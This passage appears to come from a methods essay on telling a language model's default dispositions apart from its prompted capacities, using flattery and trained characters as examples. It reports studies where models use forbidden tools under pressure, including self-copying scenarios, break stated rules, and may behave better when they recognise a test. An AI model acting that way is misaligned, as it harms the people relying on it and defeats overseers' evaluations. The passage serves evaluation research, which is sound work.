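Here $S$ is the number of messages and $n$ the number of responses to each. $B$ is the variance of the flattery rate between messages, and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rate for one message. Suppose the model flatters in half of its responses to a tenth of the messages and never in response to the rest, so its default rate is 5%. With one response to each of 200 messages, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Sampling 20 responses to each message reduces it only to 1.1, while the same number of responses, one to each of 4,000 different messages, would reduce it to 0.3. Repeated sampling is still useful because it would show that the flattery comes from about 20 messages, perhaps all from users who sound upset.

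Even if none of 300 responses to different messages contains flattery, the true rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Next, she adds an instruction such as "answer as a flatterer would" to the same messages, and the same judge rates the new responses on the same scale. She should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to flatter.

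She also needs results from two other models. The model from before the candour training shows what has changed. A copy with the same pretraining and later training, but no training in flattery, shows how much any model of this kind can flatter when asked.

### How much prompting the trait needs

A single instruction gives only one point on a curve. Suppose the retrained model flatters 1% of the time by default and the comparison model 0.1%. The odds formula then predicts these rates for cues of different strength:

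| How strongly the cue favours flattery | Retrained model | Model without flattery training |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 99% |

A tester who used only the strongest cue would think the models were nearly identical. Weaker cues would show that the comparison model needs about ten times as much evidence to reach the same rate. If training had damaged the model's ability to portray a flatterer, its curve would level off below 100%.

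Real prompts aren't labelled with odds, so a tester needs another scale. Bigelow and colleagues counted examples, while Romero-Alvarado and colleagues graded the wording of their system prompts from a "mild" preference through a "strong" one to an "absolute" one. The second group's results for GPT-4o's preference between red and blue show why the intermediate steps matter. A prompt for a mild preference had almost no effect. On a scale from −3 (blue) to +3 (red), the model scored 0.13 when prompted to favour blue and 0.17 when prompted to favour red. A prompt for a strong preference moved those scores to −2.32 and 2.47. The correlation between prompt and behaviour, 0.96, doesn't show this jump.

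GPT-4o scored 0.24 when a prompt told it to have no preference, but −0.76 with no system prompt. An instruction to be neutral is therefore a cue like any other, so a tester who wants to measure the default has to leave it out.

### When the prompt teaches the trait

A detailed prompt can itself teach a model a trait. Presumably no developer has trained a chat model to prefer red things, yet all twelve models that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested followed the colour prompts closely, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Some of the prompts also supplied a decision rule. The prompt for strong risk aversion instructed the model to take the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value, so a model that merely applied this rule would look very cautious.

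A high cued rate under such a prompt shows that the model can portray the trait with that much help, but not that it retained anything from earlier training. The comparison model is the best safeguard because it gets the same information from the prompt. Short cues also help, because an instruction that only names the trait leaves the model to supply the details.

A tester can also look for details that the prompt leaves out. Suppose the old flatterer compared every poem to Keats. If the retrained model mentions Keats when told to "answer as a flatterer would" and the comparison model doesn't, the habit probably came from the earlier training. The crows in *Story Imprinting* served much the same purpose. But the mention of Keats would be evidence only of what the model can still portray, since the tester had to ask for a flatterer to get it.

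The opposite error is to test too few prompts and miss what a model has learned. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke imagine a researcher who trains a model on harmful examples that all begin with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." She tests the model with a different system prompt and finds that its behavior has barely changed. The training may have failed, or the model may have learned to be malicious mainly when given the original prompt. She can find out which by including that prompt in the test.

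This problem matters for *inoculation prompting*, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced. The method changes the training prompts to ask for an unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that cheats on its tests, so that the model learns less of it for ordinary prompts. Riché and Warncke examined seven experiments of this kind and concluded that researchers can misread the results if they don't control for differences between the training and test prompts.

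### Too little and too much of a trait

A developer who trains a model not to flatter can go too far and make it harsh. If she records only whether each response was appropriate, harshness and flattery will both lower the score, and she won't be able to tell from it which problem the model has.

The hill-shaped curve from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deals with this, because a model's tendency can miss the successful band, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, on either side. But the plain product of a rising and a falling curve peaks too low when the band is narrow, as if even a model with the ideal tendency would often fail. They therefore rescale the product:

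$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1,$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency and $r$ is half the width of the band. The probability of success is now exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to one half at its edges. For a band from −1 to 1 with $a = 1$, a model at 0 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds 57% of the time, and one at either 2 or −2 succeeds only 7% of the time.

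One of their examples offers a choice between a certain \$10, a 50% chance of \$30, and a 1% chance of \$500. The 50% chance of \$30 has the highest expected value, at \$15. A somewhat cautious model takes the \$10 and a reckless one gambles on the \$500, so both answer incorrectly. To tell such models apart, the researchers use many questions with different bands and find the value of $\theta$ that makes the pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

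This gives a direction as well as a size, unlike a success rate. But GPT-4.1 assigned the bands from written descriptions of each level, so the estimates depend on its judgement. The tested model also gets a single $\theta$ for all situations, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that two numbers might describe it better. A model that is effusive about poems and contemptuous of code could get a moderate $\theta$ that fits neither behaviour.

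### Pressure without a request

Some tendencies may appear only when behaving well has a drawback. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models released in 2024 and 2025 in 979 workplace scenarios covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and *self-proliferation*, in which an AI copies itself or gains resources without permission. The model had a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause.

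The safe tool always returned an error. Up to twelve messages then pressed the model to finish the job, citing deadlines, financial losses, plans to replace it or other pressures. A model failed a scenario if it used the forbidden tool at any point. None of the messages told the model to use that tool, so these failures count towards a default rate, though one measured in unusually harsh situations.

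| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically without pressure but very differently under it. A tester who sampled only situations without pressure would have given them the same default rate.

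However, the models under pressure also had more opportunities to fail. A model with a 5% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages, from the first task message to the last pressure message, would fail 49% of scenarios even if the pressure had no effect. For GPT-4o, over 90% of the misuse came immediately after a pressure message, so the messages probably did matter. A control group that received twelve neutral reminders instead would show how much the pressure mattered.

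Sehwag and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability is largely separate from its tendency to misbehave. They base this on a correlation of about 0.10 between models' behaviour and their LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chat answers. With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Its direction is also unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as a correlation with misbehaviour and in another as a correlation with safety. These results don't establish that capability and the tendency to misbehave are separate, although they give little reason to expect more capable models to behave better.

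### Telling a model to stop role-playing

Another approach is to tell a model to drop its character and see how it then behaves. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a sycophantic one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained the small models to favor its answers over their own. They then trained each small model on its own reflections about itself and on conversations it had held with itself.

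The researchers took 500 user messages and added eight instructions to break character, such as one to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to the model's "real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each response expressed. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. On average, the trained models' characters stayed recognisable more often than those produced by system prompts or steering.

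In a second test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model took over when the user said, "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a character's responses it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, was between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the model was trained without the reflections and conversations, the score was between 0.66 and 0.84.

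These tests can distinguish a character that depends on the prompt from one that training has made the default. They don't show whether the model could still behave differently if asked. A model that stays sarcastic when told to be natural might also stay sarcastic when asked for a gentle bedtime story, and Maiya and colleagues would need to test this with such requests. The classifier also recognises a manner of speaking. That suits sarcasm, which shows in almost any sentence, but it is less suited to judging whether a character means harm, which depends on what its advice would do.

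The test is harder to interpret for a trait that training was meant to remove. If the developer tells her candid model to stop pretending and it starts to flatter, the old default may have returned, or the instruction may have prompted the model to portray some other character. A copy that was not trained against flattery would help distinguish these explanations. That copy should start from the same base model, because some models have a more rigid personality to begin with. Interconnects, a newsletter by one of the researchers behind the character training, gives Qwen as an example.

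A 2026 replication tested ten of the characters both in chat and outside it. In chat, the classifier's scores were again high, between 0.86 and 0.94. The same trained models also did tasks with simulated tools that ended with sending an email, and the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55 on the text of those emails. Guessing would give about 0.09, and models without character training scored close to that, so part of the character had carried over.

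Most of the drop disappeared when the models drafted an email without the tool-using setup, so the setup seems to have been the main cause. If the main cause had been that the classifier, which had learned from chat responses, was bad at recognising characters in emails, the drop should have remained. A default rate measured in chat may therefore be far too high or too low for the same model when it uses tools.

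### Abilities that depend on the manner

The paired design also assumes that a model can use what it knows in any manner it is prompted to use. An informal experiment from 2026 tested this assumption on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers trained the model on two tasks at once, each with its own manner, such as chess puzzles with answers in bold and a table-lookup task with answers in plain text. They then swapped the manners and measured how much of its performance the model lost.

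On the lookup task and on questions about recent news, the model did almost as well in the manner it hadn't practised when the two manners were bold and plain text, or a hesitant and a confident tone. But a model that had learned to reason step by step through the news questions struggled to answer them directly. Transfer was also much weaker on chess puzzles, even between bold and plain text. After about 5,000 training steps, the model began to get worse at chess in the manner it hadn't practised.

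The model had tied part of its chess ability to using bold type, which doesn't help find a checkmate. Harder tasks may encourage this, although the chess answers were also longer. The model also increasingly ignored instructions to change its manner, and the researchers stopped reporting results once it followed them less than half the time. If portraying a character works similarly, a low cued rate could mean that the model has the ability but can't use it in the voice the prompt requested. A tester should try several quite different requests before concluding that the ability is gone.

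### Test awareness and questionnaires

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a model flatters its users 10% of the time, but recognises 80% of a tester's messages as a test and never flatters in response to those. The tester will measure a default rate of 2%, and more messages of the same kind will make her more confident in that wrong figure.

PropensityBench tested something close to this problem by telling models that oversight was weakening, until the stated chance of anyone detecting a risky action was 0.01%. Models misused the forbidden tool under this pressure, as they did under the others. But a model can read that nobody is watching its fictional workplace and still recognise the scenario as a test. Recognising the test could lower the rate of misuse, or raise it if the model concludes that nothing real will follow. To look for either effect, a tester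 can compare the model's responses to messages from real users with its responses to obviously artificial ones that offer the same opportunity to show the trait.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing a model's behaviour. Maiya and colleagues cite research in which chat models' descriptions of their own personalities agreed only weakly with how people perceived them. They also cite work in which giving a model a persona in the prompt changed its self-descriptions more than its behaviour. Sehwag and colleagues asked their models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The models said they were not more than 99% of the time, but used them in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios under pressure. Because the question was about the rules, this gap shows that the models broke rules they could state, not that they misjudged their own habits.

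Maiya and colleagues told a model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, and a judge inferred the trait from the model's response to an ordinary message. They used 25,000 such responses to rank about 150 traits for each model. The rankings of the three original models had an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after all three had learned the same loving character. This method uses what a model writes to a user instead of what it claims about itself in a questionnaire. But the prompt names both traits and requires one of them, so the ranking compares cued behaviours and can't replace a measure of how often the model shows each trait by default.

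### What each pattern of results permits

The table below assumes that a developer has trained a model to stop showing a trait, that the tester has used enough situations and cues of several strengths, and that the comparison model differs only in never having been trained in the trait.

| Default rate after training | Cued rate after training | Comparison model | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
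| Low | High | Responds to cues in the same way | Training lowered the default. The portrayal is no evidence that the disposition persists. |
| Low | High, even with weak cues | Needs much stronger cues | The earlier training left a trace. It affects users to the extent that weak cues occur in ordinary conversations. |
| Low overall, but high in some situations without a request | Any | Stays low in those situations | The model has a conditional disposition, probably from its earlier training. |
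| Low in obvious tests, higher with realistic messages | Any | Any | The obvious tests understate the default rate. |
| Low | Low for every request tried, with few refusals | High | Training probably damaged the capacity, though an untried request might still succeed. |
| Low | Low because the model refuses | High | The model declines to portray the trait. Its capacity remains unknown. |
| Still high | High | Low default rate | The disposition persists in the situations tested. |
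| Still high | Low | Any | The request itself interferes. The model has the capacity, since it shows the trait unasked. |
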